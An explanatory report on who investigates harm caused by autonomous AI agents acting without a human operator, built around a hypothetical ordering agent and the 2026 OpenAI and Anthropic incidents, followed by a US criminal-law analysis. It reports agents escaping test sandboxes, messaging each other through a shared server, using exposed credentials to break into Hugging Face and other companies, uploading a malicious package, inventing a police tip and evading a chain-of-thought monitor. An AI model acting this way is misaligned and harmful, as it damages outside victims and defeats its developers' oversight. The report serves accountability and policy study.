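# Who investigates when an autonomous AI agent causes harm with no human operator

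## What "no human operator" means and what an investigation has to establish

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a browser or a command line, that carries out a task over many steps on its own. Businesses use agents to write software, answer customers and place orders. Sometimes an agent causes harm, and someone has to find out what happened, decide who is responsible and remedy the harm. Police forces, courts and regulators have long done this for harm that people cause, but they have much less experience with harm that nobody chose. In July 2026, for example, agents that the AI company OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

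Agents run in a loop. The model plans the next step, the software around it carries out that step with a tool, and the result goes back to the model as input. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, treat this loop as the difference between an agent and a model that only answers a prompt. The loop also creates a legal problem. Nobody writes the steps down beforehand, so a person can give an agent a harmless task and learn only afterwards how it went about it. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, use a broader definition, which covers any system using AI to choose and take actions towards a goal without a human approving each one. It includes drones and robots, as well as agents created by other agents, whose involvement makes the search for a responsible person longer.

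### The parties

Suppose a small furniture maker uses an agent to reorder hinges. One Friday evening, the supplier's website starts returning an error after every order, even though the orders go through. The agent treats each error as a failed purchase and tries again, in many browser sessions at once. By Sunday it has sent 400,000 requests, the supplier's ordering system is down, and other customers cannot buy anything until Monday.

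The developer in this story is the company that trained the model. The deployer is the furniture maker, which put the agent to work. One company can be both, as when an AI company tests its own agents. An operator is a person who directs or supervises the agent while it acts. There was none that weekend because the purchasing clerk had gone home. The model host is the company on whose computers the model runs, and its records link each call to the model with a customer's account. The supplier is the victim.

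*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes almost the same accident, in which a badly configured price-monitoring agent overwhelms another company's system. The paper uses "operator" for whoever deploys the agent. For questions of blame, it helps to distinguish the deployer from the person controlling the agent, since the furniture maker had a deployer's duties all weekend while nobody was controlling the agent.

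### Three situations behind one phrase

In the most familiar situation, everyone knows whose agent it was, and nobody told it to do the harmful thing. The supplier telephones on Monday and the furniture maker admits that the agent is its own. The break-ins of 2026 were of this kind. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that no human at OpenAI, its rival Anthropic or any other leading AI company directed or even suggested them. The company is then easy to find, but it is unclear whether a company must answer for an act that none of its people chose, and which company must answer if the developer and the deployer are different firms. Developers admit to the same uncertainty. Blycha and colleagues quote Anthropic's filing for its public share sale, in which the company tells investors that it is unclear when an agent's actions bind the user or the business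 that deployed it, and that Anthropic may face claims even where the customer configured or supervised the agent.

A different problem arises when a deployer exists but nobody can identify it. Suppose the 400,000 requests come from rented servers and no furniture maker admits responsibility. The supplier can see the traffic and its source addresses, but not which model or whose account produced it. The model host can see the account and every call to the model, but not the website that went down. Chocron and colleagues call this an observability gap, and neither side can close it alone. The deployer may be a fraudster in hiding or a business that doesn't know what its agent did. The think tank Interface points out in *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) that sometimes the victim doesn't even know an agent was involved.

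Finally, there may no longer be anyone in charge of the agent. Suppose the furniture maker went bankrupt in the spring, but the agent is still buying hinges because the account was prepaid. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that lack an accountable person "by design", because someone set them up to act on their own behalf, from those that lack one "by circumstance", because they outlived their owner or became separated from them. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and causes harm years after its owner has died. Reid and colleagues also describe agents that copy themselves, obtain computing power and evade shutdown, so that copies keep running after an organisation believes it has switched them off.

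The evidence for this last situation is thinner than for the other two. Leibo and colleagues offer a thought experiment, and Reid and colleagues list it in a catalogue of risks. It still deserves attention because Blycha and colleagues, citing work that Anthropic published in October 2026 on whether AI models can copy themselves without access to a data centre, expect that models may soon be able to do so. Someone may still be responsible for an agent that no one controls. Reid and colleagues hold that the acts of leftover copies are attributable to the organisation that first deployed them, even though no one there is watching.

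An investigator rarely knows at first which of these situations applies. Hugging Face initially faced an unknown attacker and only later a known company. An inquiry into an anonymous flood of requests may lead to a furniture maker, which may be bankrupt.

### What counts as an incident

The usual reference point is a pair of definitions from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, set them out. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to harm of at least one of these kinds:

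- injury or other damage to people's health;
- disruption in the running of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, to communities or to the environment.

An AI hazard is an event or a set of circumstances, again involving an AI system, that could plausibly turn into an incident.

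The OECD clarifies that its definitions of incident and hazard cover agentic systems, including harm that arises when two systems interact. Financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation count as harm to property, so the supplier's losses that weekend make the event an incident. If its website had blocked the repeat orders in time, the near miss would have been a hazard. The definitions also cover harm during development, before a system is on the market, which includes harm caused by agents that escape from a test. Neither definition depends on intention, so an act that no one directed can qualify.

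### Five tasks, and who can do them today

Any investigation has to detect the harm, trace the agent, preserve the records, explain the cause, assign responsibility, and determine a remedy. Different parties have the means to do each.

Detection depends largely on victims, because the damage shows up on their side. In a letter to OpenAI, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen colleagues from other states said that the company identified its own agents as the intruders only after Hugging Face had noticed the break-in and told the FBI. Developers can also catch misbehaviour through their own monitoring, but outsiders then depend on them to disclose it. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI had made public only 27 of the more than 80 occasions on which it acknowledged to investigators that it lost control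 of agents in testing.

Attribution means tracing an agent's act to the account, person or company behind it, and it requires both the victim's evidence and the model host's records. Chocron and colleagues think existing methods are good enough for a single case, in which investigators combine platform records, server logs, payment trails and court orders until they have a name. They doubt that investigators could do this thousands of times, since every case needs a separate inquiry across several organisations. Police and courts can compel a host to name an account holder, but a victim acting alone has to ask or sue. If the deployer runs the model on its own machines, there is no outside host to ask.

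Several parties hold the records an investigator needs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the activity log, a time-stamped record of the agent's inputs, outputs and tool use; documentation of the system and access to it; and details of the tools. In the hinge case, the supplier holds its server logs, the furniture maker holds its instructions to the agent, and the model host holds the calls. Each can preserve or delete its own share. Outsiders can only press them to preserve the records, as the fifteen attorneys general did within weeks of the Hugging Face intrusion, when they listed eleven categories of material and warned that a court could punish the destruction of evidence.

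Once investigators know whose agent it was, they have to find out why it did what it did. Ezell and colleagues sort causes into three groups, and the hinge case has a possible cause in each. Training may have rewarded the model for persisting until a task is complete (a system factor), the supplier's site returned a misleading error (a contextual factor), and the agent mistook a completed order for a failed one (a cognitive error). To determine which of these caused the harm, or how they combined, an investigator would want the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text it wrote before acting. Public incident databases usually lack this text because companies contribute to them voluntarily and the text can be sensitive. For now, the developer and the deployer are best placed to explain the cause, but they also have the most to lose from the explanation.

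A model host can stop the harm within minutes by suspending an account, but that does not establish who is responsible or compensate anyone. Companies can settle between themselves. If they do not, only a court or a public authority can impose an outcome, and the outcomes available depend on the kind of inquiry.

### Four kinds of inquiry

In a criminal inquiry, police and prosecutors try to establish whether a person or company committed an offence and should be punished for it. In common-law countries such as the United States and Britain, they must prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, the highest standard of proof. For most serious offences they must also prove mens rea, a guilty state of mind such as intent or knowledge. Under the main US hacking law, Johnson notes, prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. At the furniture maker,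 they would look for someone who meant to flood the supplier, and would probably find only a clerk who had gone home for the weekend and had no such intent.

A civil suit has a different purpose, usually to compensate the victim. The claimant has to show only that its version is more likely than not, a standard called the balance of probabilities or, in the United States, the preponderance of the evidence. According to Interface, the claimant must still identify a harm, show that a particular party was responsible for it, and prove that reasonable care would have prevented it. Under strict liability the claimant can skip the last requirement. The supplier looks fairly well placed against the furniture maker, since lost orders are easy to count and a cap on repeat purchases would have been a simple precaution. The supplier would have a harder time against the developer, which had never heard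 of either company.

Regulators look at whether a company followed the rules that govern it, and they can start even if nobody has lost money. They can often demand documents before they accuse anyone. The Alabama Attorney General (2026), for example, ordered OpenAI to produce records under the state's law on deceptive trade practices. Regulators use orders and fines to enforce the rules and protect the public. The standard of proof varies with the statute, but courts generally apply the civil standard to civil penalties.

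An investigation can be hard to separate from a civil suit, because regulators often end up suing. California's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena, an order to hand over evidence, on 30 September 2026 and sued on 16 November. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of answering the subpoena with little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages. According to Xinhua, California wants a court order to end the alleged practices, $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, the return of improperly obtained money and the surrender of profits.

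A no-blame investigation aims only to prevent future accidents and leaves guilt and compensation to others. Aviation is the usual model. Because there is no defendant, investigators can name a probable cause, or several contributing ones, on evidence that would not meet a court's standard of proof. They can also look well beyond the last mistake. Ezell and colleagues point to a scheme for classifying aviation accidents that covers the unsafe act, the conditions around it, the quality of supervision and decisions by the organisation. In the hinges case, such an inquiry might recommend a limit on retries and clearer error messages, but it would not compensate the supplier.

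There are five views on who should lead the investigation. Some people would rely on police and prosecutors under existing criminal law, some on the civil courts, and some on regulators who can demand reports and answers. Others want accident investigators who don't assign blame, and others would start by making every agent traceable to someone responsible for it. All five views face the same three disputes: whether investigators can get the evidence, whether the records are enough to establish a cause, and what anyone can do when no owner is found.

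## The 2026 incidents and how each was traced

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which their agents acted on other people's computer systems without an operator directing them. Nearly all of these happened while the companies were testing or training models. In those cases, the company was the developer, deployer and model host, and it held most of the records an investigator would want. Tracing the break-ins still took between nine days and about seven months, even though these should be the easiest cases to trace.

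### What OpenAI saw before the intrusion

The intrusion at Hugging Face began during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which agents have to find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep the agents off the internet. The agents got out through a shared internal server that they could fetch software packages from.

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026 begins on 8 May, when an agent stuck on a spreadsheet task tried and failed to reach the internet through the package server. On 12 May another agent left a note on the server asking other agents to upload a file it was missing. Others found such notes and added their own, until they were using the server as a message board. On 13 May an agent looked for the same file on Hugging Face's website with a user's access token that was already public. By 26 May agents had found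 a route to the open internet, and some used six more exposed tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity is connected to the July intrusion, but its agents were using other people's Hugging Face credentials two months before Hugging Face detected an attack.

OpenAI staff saw part of this as it happened. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team observed an agent using the message board in late May and noticed instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders linked the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

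Heavy agent traffic knocked the server out late on 4 July. The next day responders found an unauthorised account on it and other signs that someone had taken administrator-level control. They took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI reported a flaw to JFrog, which makes the server software, on 6 July and restarted its own cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

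OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. By the company's own account, its staff had come across the board twice by then, but it failed to get this evidence to the people who could have acted on it. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

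### The break-in and the victim's reconstruction

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into some of the live systems that run Hugging Face's service, looking for answers to their test. According to OpenAI, they ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Estimates of the number of agents involved range from "hundreds", in the California Attorney General's complaint, to more than 1,200, in BBC reporting summarised in *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (bdnews24.com News Service, 2026).

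Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days. Its monitoring uses a language model to separate security signals from everyday noise, and several signals together pointed to a compromise. On 16 July the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which said that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the entire intrusion. The company had also reported the matter to law enforcement. A later letter from state attorneys general, *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), identifies the agency as the FBI.

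By then Hugging Face had used its own AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 recorded events, too many for its staff to read quickly. The agents helped the company rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the attackers had touched and separate real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models, which it could reach only through their providers' servers. The requests contained large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked them because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. A victim without the staff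 or hardware to run a large model would have taken much longer to analyse the log. OpenAI (2026) later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models for security work.

Hugging Face did not know whose agents these were. The models behind them belonged to a developer that had reduced their safeguards for a test. Hugging Face's disclosure does not mention that possibility, and a victim had little reason to think of it in July 2026. The company instead considered whether someone had tricked a commercial model into ignoring its safeguards or was running an open-weight model that had none.

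### How OpenAI and Hugging Face made the match

OpenAI learned of the disclosure and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. As far as their published accounts show, neither company yet suspected that the attacker's agents were OpenAI's.

On 19 July OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring flagged unusual activity involving credentials for the package server. Agents had moved on to attacking OpenAI's own research systems, and this later activity triggered the alert, which was not directly related to Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and began stopping the test.

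OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations on 20 July. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's platform, and they contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own intrusion. Its investigation had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package server. With these three matches, the companies could be fairly sure that they were investigating the same incident.

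Investigators can close the observability gap that Chocron and colleagues describe by exchanging information, as Hugging Face and OpenAI did. Hugging Face could not have identified the agents from its log alone. OpenAI had Hugging Face's credentials but needed Hugging Face, the victim, to confirm what they meant. The exchange worked quickly because both companies were willing to talk, had competent security teams and already did business together.

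OpenAI publicly admitted its involvement on 21 July. The day before, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company had described a separate incident in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. A week after the admission, Hugging Face published a fuller reconstruction, to which OpenAI contributed and which was 23 pages long according to Fortune (2026).

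OpenAI found more victims by searching its own records, whereas Hugging Face had been alerted by its own alarm. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI said that the agents had used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the attack. They used one account as a relay and staging point and another to store data, and only read from the remaining two. OpenAI promised to notify the services' owners.

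### Did OpenAI find out for itself?

The accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of the attack. In its first announcement, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. In the later technical report, as in the sequence above, OpenAI's own alert comes first, then OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, and the two establish the link together. California alleges in its complaint of 16 November that, by OpenAI's own claim, the company became aware of its loss of control only after Hugging Face had told it of the attack. Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) similarly reports that OpenAI did not notice the hacking until well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and someone had alerted the FBI.

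OpenAI learned three things at different times, which explains some of the conflict. By 17 July, it had learned from Hugging Face's disclosure that Hugging Face had been attacked. On 19 July, it learned from its own alert that its agents were misbehaving. On 20 July, it learned from evidence held by both companies that the two were connected. California's version is hard to reconcile with the 19 July date, because on OpenAI's timeline nobody at Hugging Face told OpenAI that its agents were out of control.

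OpenAI's timeline is more detailed and probably the better guide to the sequence, but the company has an obvious interest in showing that its monitoring worked. California makes its allegations on information and belief, and complains that OpenAI gave it little that wasn't already public. An outsider cannot settle the point without OpenAI's internal messages.

Whether OpenAI's version is right matters less than it may seem. Even if every detail is correct, the alarm went off eight days after the first break-in at Hugging Face, and because the agents had attacked OpenAI. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, there would have been no alert on 19 July to prompt the company to look.

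### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and halted all such tests the same day. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the results. By 24 July, the company had found three incidents in 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. The earliest incident dated from April.

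In each one Claude was trying to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but owing to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that had built the tests, it did. The consequences varied:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. Over four runs it took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's live data.
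- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public registry for the programming language Python. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour, and one of them belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude then used to get further in.
- An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

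Anthropic started with the complete record of a known agent and had to work out whom it had harmed, the reverse of the Hugging Face case, where the victim was known but the culprit was not. Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. By 30 July it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had detected anything. PyPI's automated defences had removed the malicious package, but nobody had traced it to an AI company, so Anthropic had to explain to PyPI's staff what the package was.

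Anthropic contrasts its "proactive review" with OpenAI's experience. The contrast is fair in that no victim had complained, but Anthropic had held the records for months, and nobody searched them for this kind of problem until OpenAI's experience prompted it. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed the records more thoroughly and that monitoring the tests in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

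In August, while assembling records for METR, an outside evaluator, Anthropic found a set of transcripts (full records of runs, including the chain of thought) that the July review had missed. The set included a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. The company attributed the miss to its reliance on an AI agent for the search, which it had used because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly.

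Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, well beyond cybersecurity tests. A first pass for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe, Anthropic reported on 9 September.

That result is somewhat reassuring, because the wider search recovered every incident Anthropic already knew about. But Anthropic was again relying on an AI model to judge what other AI models had done, and its own tests showed how this can go wrong. A new kind of monitor it tried, which reads the chain of thought, would have missed the PyPI attack because Claude's written reasoning led it to treat the whole environment as a simulation. In July Anthropic had attributed the incidents mainly to an operational failure, but by September, after re-running parts of the transcripts,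 it had concluded that the models themselves had reasoned in a biased way and behaved recklessly.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a report on another case involving Claude on 4 August. According to Anthropic's summary in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond what the test allowed in nine of the institute's 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its normal practice at the time but no longer is. It did not need to trace the agent because it was running the test itself.

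### The false murder tip in Philadelphia

ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, made up a tip about an unsolved murder. The tip was submitted through a form on a Philadelphia police website at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July. In it, the model wrote as a witness who had seen a person matching "the description" near the scene.

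Anthropic had an automated process in which Claude invented and performed example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The instructions barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying things or sending anything destructive, but did not forbid it from filling in forms. Nobody chose the police website, asked for a tip or was watching when Claude sent one.

The police system marked the message as spam, and it never reached homicide detectives. This prevented any harm to the murder inquiry, but it also left the police with no reason to investigate the sender. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude submitted it, and shut down the process responsible. It told the police nine days later, on 7 October, and published its findings on 9 October.

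The police department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable" and demanded stronger safeguards to keep AI systems from affecting city systems without the city's knowledge. Department officials also met representatives of Anthropic, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026). By then the police had nothing left to trace, because the company responsible had identified itself and told them at the same time that the tip was false and that an AI agent had written it.

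The discovery came nearly three weeks after Anthropic announced the results of its search of 481 million transcripts. Investigators usually find what a search is designed to find, and this one was designed to find break-ins and other incidents of similar gravity, which a few false sentences in a web form don't resemble. But a false statement to the police can be serious even without hacking. If the spam filter had let the message through, detectives might have spent time looking for the person it described.

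Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the tip as one of four kinds of behaviour. Claude had also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the cases involved websites run by federal, state and local agencies. In one, according to the State Department, an Anthropic agent filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Anthropic judged that all these cases had minimal real-world impact. It briefed the White House and notified each agency involved, but did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

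### More than 80 losses of control

On 28 July OpenAI said it had found no other activity as large or as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion. In September it disclosed six more reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour (CBS News, *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*). The BBC reported that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government website and gained access to private data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. California's complaint mentions attacks on foreign government databases holding sensitive health information, which may include the same case.

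California's investigation revealed the largest number of incidents. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the attorney general's office opened the investigation in September. According to the complaint, OpenAI then admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

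An agent can escape its developer's control without harming anyone outside the company, so the 80 incidents may not all resemble the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents, for example, spent part of July attacking OpenAI itself. The figure doesn't show how many incidents harmed outsiders, but it does mean that most of the incidents OpenAI knows about have no public history. For most of those, outsiders don't know when they happened or who, if anyone, was harmed, and can't check whether OpenAI traced them promptly.

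### What the cases have in common

The best-documented incidents compare as follows.

| Incident | Who detected it | Who traced it | Delay | Public body told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion, 11–13 July | Hugging Face | OpenAI and Hugging Face, by comparing evidence | 9 days from the first break-in to the match | FBI, by Hugging Face |
| Three break-ins during Anthropic's tests, from April | Anthropic | Anthropic | Up to about 3 months | None mentioned in Anthropic's July report, only the affected organisations and PyPI |
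| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6, January | Anthropic | Anthropic | About 7 months | Anthropic reported notifying the affected parties |
| Mythos 5 in the UK institute's tests | UK AI Security Institute | UK AI Security Institute | No tracing needed, since the institute ran the test | The institute is itself a public body |
| False tip to Philadelphia police, 18 July | Anthropic | Anthropic | 72 days to discovery, 81 until the police knew | Philadelphia police and the White House |

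Only one of the victims in the table is known to have recognised an attack by an AI agent, and that victim was an AI company. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing. The Philadelphia police had received a message that looked like spam. If victims with ordinary defences cannot tell that an agent has harmed them, investigations that start only after a complaint will miss most cases of this kind.

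In every case, tracing depended on the records of whoever was running the agent. No police force or regulator identified an agent before its developer did, and the one public body that did its own tracing had the records because it had run the test. Matching an incident to an agent took nine days when a victim had the rest of the evidence, but months when it depended on the developer deciding to search. Five cases are too few to prove that victims' evidence speeds up tracing, and Hugging Face was an unusually capable victim, but the pattern is what one would expect if developers have little reason to search unprompted.

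Hugging Face's disclosure led OpenAI to make contact on 17 July, OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to start its review, and Anthropic's work with METR on the first three incidents uncovered the fourth. None of these steps required a court order. Each depended on a company publishing something it could have kept private, at least for a while.

The table is also a skewed sample, because it includes only incidents that someone has traced. None of them involves a business using an agent bought from someone else, like the furniture maker, or a person running an open-weight model at home. In the furniture maker's case, the model host would have a record of the calls but no particular reason to read it. With a model run at home, there may be no transcripts that anyone else can read. The delays in such cases could well be longer than seven months, and some of the harm may never be traced to an agent.

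## The case for police and prosecutors under existing criminal law

Hugging Face reported the July intrusion to law enforcement before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. Some lawyers think criminal investigators should take charge of such cases, because the same conduct by people would plainly be a crime. Johnson reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing around the end of September 2026 that if you replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports about OpenAI, they read like an indictment that includes the defendant's confession.

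### What police can do that a victim cannot

In the United States, federal prosecutors can use a grand jury, a panel of citizens that hears evidence in secret, to demand documents and testimony from any company that holds part of the record. With a judge's warrant, police can also search premises and seize computers. In a single inquiry, investigators could therefore collect Hugging Face's logs, OpenAI's internal messages and the account records of the services in between, even if the companies did not want to cooperate. A company, unlike its employees, has no right to refuse on the grounds that it would incriminate itself.

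Police can also start investigating before they have a suspect, which helps when the deployer is anonymous. The Justice Department's *9-48.000*, its policy on computer crime charges, lets prosecutors act to preserve electronic evidence before they have completed the usual internal consultations, because such evidence often disappears very quickly.

Reviewers who depend on a company's permission have much less freedom than prosecutors. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face should be ringing alarm bells* (2026) lists complaints about the outside investigation by METR and the research group Redwood. OpenAI gave them only six days on site and limited their investigation to the attack on Hugging Face, leaving out the agents' earlier attempts to escape. A company can challenge a grand jury's subpoena in court, but it can't set the terms of the inquiry in advance.

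Deterrence is another argument for using criminal law. A large company may treat a civil penalty as a business cost, but its managers can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders. The Justice Department tells its prosecutors to consider a case's deterrent value, and says that a new area of crime or a novel technique may call for more deterrence.

Existing law also lets investigators ask what a company knew. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, an Associated Press report (Tucker, 2026), quotes Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, who compares the developers to a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The owner didn't want the tiger to hurt anyone but knew that it could, Nelson said. In OpenAI's case, investigators would want to question the on-call staff who saw agents using the package server as a message board on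 27 June and advised against stopping the test.

Covering up an incident can itself be a crime. In 2022 a federal jury convicted Joe Sullivan, formerly Uber's chief security officer, of obstructing a government investigation and concealing a felony after outsiders stole the company's data. If a developer's staff destroyed activity logs or lied to the FBI about an agent, prosecutors could charge them without deciding whether the agent's own act was a crime.

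### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, offence by offence

Finding an offence that fits the intrusion itself is much harder. The main candidate is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law from the 1980s. Berris (2020), in *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and the 116th Congress*, counts seven categories of prohibited conduct. The table follows the wording in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030* (2015) and splits the damage category into its three offences. In practice, a "protected computer" is almost any computer connected to the internet.

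| Offence | What prosecutors must prove about the defendant's mind | Longest prison term, first offence | An agent nobody told to break in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining national security secrets and passing them on or keeping them | Knowing access, reason to believe the secrets could harm the country or help another, and wilful disclosure or retention | 10 years | No person knew of the access |
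| Obtaining information from a protected computer | Intentional access without authorisation | 1 year, or 5 if done for gain, to further another crime or civil wrong, or for information worth over $5,000 | Fits the acts at Hugging Face, but no person intended the access |
| Trespassing on a non-public federal computer | Intentional access without authorisation | 1 year | Same gap |
| Fraud by means of access | Knowing access and intent to defraud | 5 years | No person meant to defraud |
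| Damage by transmitting code or commands | Knowing transmission and intentional damage | 10 years if a listed harm follows | A person may have started the agent, but without meaning to cause damage |
| Reckless damage after a break-in | Intentional access, then recklessness about damage | 5 years if a listed harm follows | Recklessness is plausible, intentional access is not |
| Any damage and loss after a break-in | Intentional access only | 1 year | Same gap |
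| Trafficking in passwords | Knowing conduct and intent to defraud | 1 year | No person meant to defraud |
| Extortion involving a computer | Intent to extort | 5 years | No person made or meant a threat |

The listed harms include losses of at least $5,000 within a year, physical injury, a threat to public safety and damage to ten or more protected computers. "Damage" covers any impairment of a system's availability, including an outage.

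The supplier's lost weekend of orders would probably qualify as damage. The furniture maker knowingly sent the agent to the supplier's site, but it meant to buy hinges, and the site was open to customers, so neither the transmission offence nor the break-in offences fit. If the supplier had reached the purchasing clerk on Saturday and told the furniture maker to keep its agent off the site, and the clerk had left it running, prosecutors would have a human decision to examine. Under the Justice Department's policy, a clear message withdrawing permission can help prove that a defendant knew its access was unauthorised.

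Critics of the developers often use the word "reckless", which in criminal law means consciously ignoring a serious and unjustified risk. Kapko (2026) reports in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that Senator Josh Hawley used it to describe decisions by OpenAI's leaders. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor in Los Angeles, told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. The hacking law is poorly suited to such a case because its reckless damage offence applies only to someone who has already broken in on purpose. Carelessness about whether an agent gets out is not enough.

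The false tip in Philadelphia raises the same difficulty under another law. In Pennsylvania, it is a crime for a person to pretend to give police information about an offence when they know they have none. Claude invented the witness, but nobody at Anthropic knew about the message until September.

### What Morris intended

The best-known precedent on unintended computer damage is the Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, had written a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Each copy checked whether the next machine already had the worm, to avoid overloading it. Morris worried that programmers would block the worm by making their machines falsely report that they already had it, so he programmed it to copy itself anyway every seventh time it received that response.

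Robert Morris had badly underestimated how often his worm would check whether a computer already had a copy. After he released it on 2 November 1988, computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research facilities. Dealing with the worm cost from $200 to more than $53,000 at each site.

Morris argued on appeal that prosecutors had to prove he meant to cause the damage. The judges disagreed, citing a change in the wording of the offence. In the 1984 version, Congress had put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage, but in 1986 it put "intentionally" only before the access. Prosecutors therefore had to prove only that Morris intended the unauthorised access. His conviction stood, with three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Congress has since rewritten the damage offences, but the two that require intentional unauthorised access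 still do not require intent to cause damage.

This means that unforeseen damage is no excuse, but it helps less in prosecuting an AI company than it first appears to. Morris designed the worm to enter other people's computers by exploiting software flaws and guessing passwords, and he was wrong only about how many copies it would make. At Hugging Face, nobody intended the entry itself. The Second Circuit also relied on a Senate report showing that Congress wanted to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access, which is close to how a developer would describe an escape from a test.

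A prosecutor could reply that OpenAI, like Morris, had set software to work breaking into computers. But OpenAI aimed its agents at test targets and tried to keep them off the internet, whereas Morris released his worm onto the internet. OpenAI would find it harder to defend restarting its tests on 7 July, two days after it found signs that someone had taken over the package server. Even so, that decision looks more like evidence of recklessness than of a wish to enter Hugging Face's systems.

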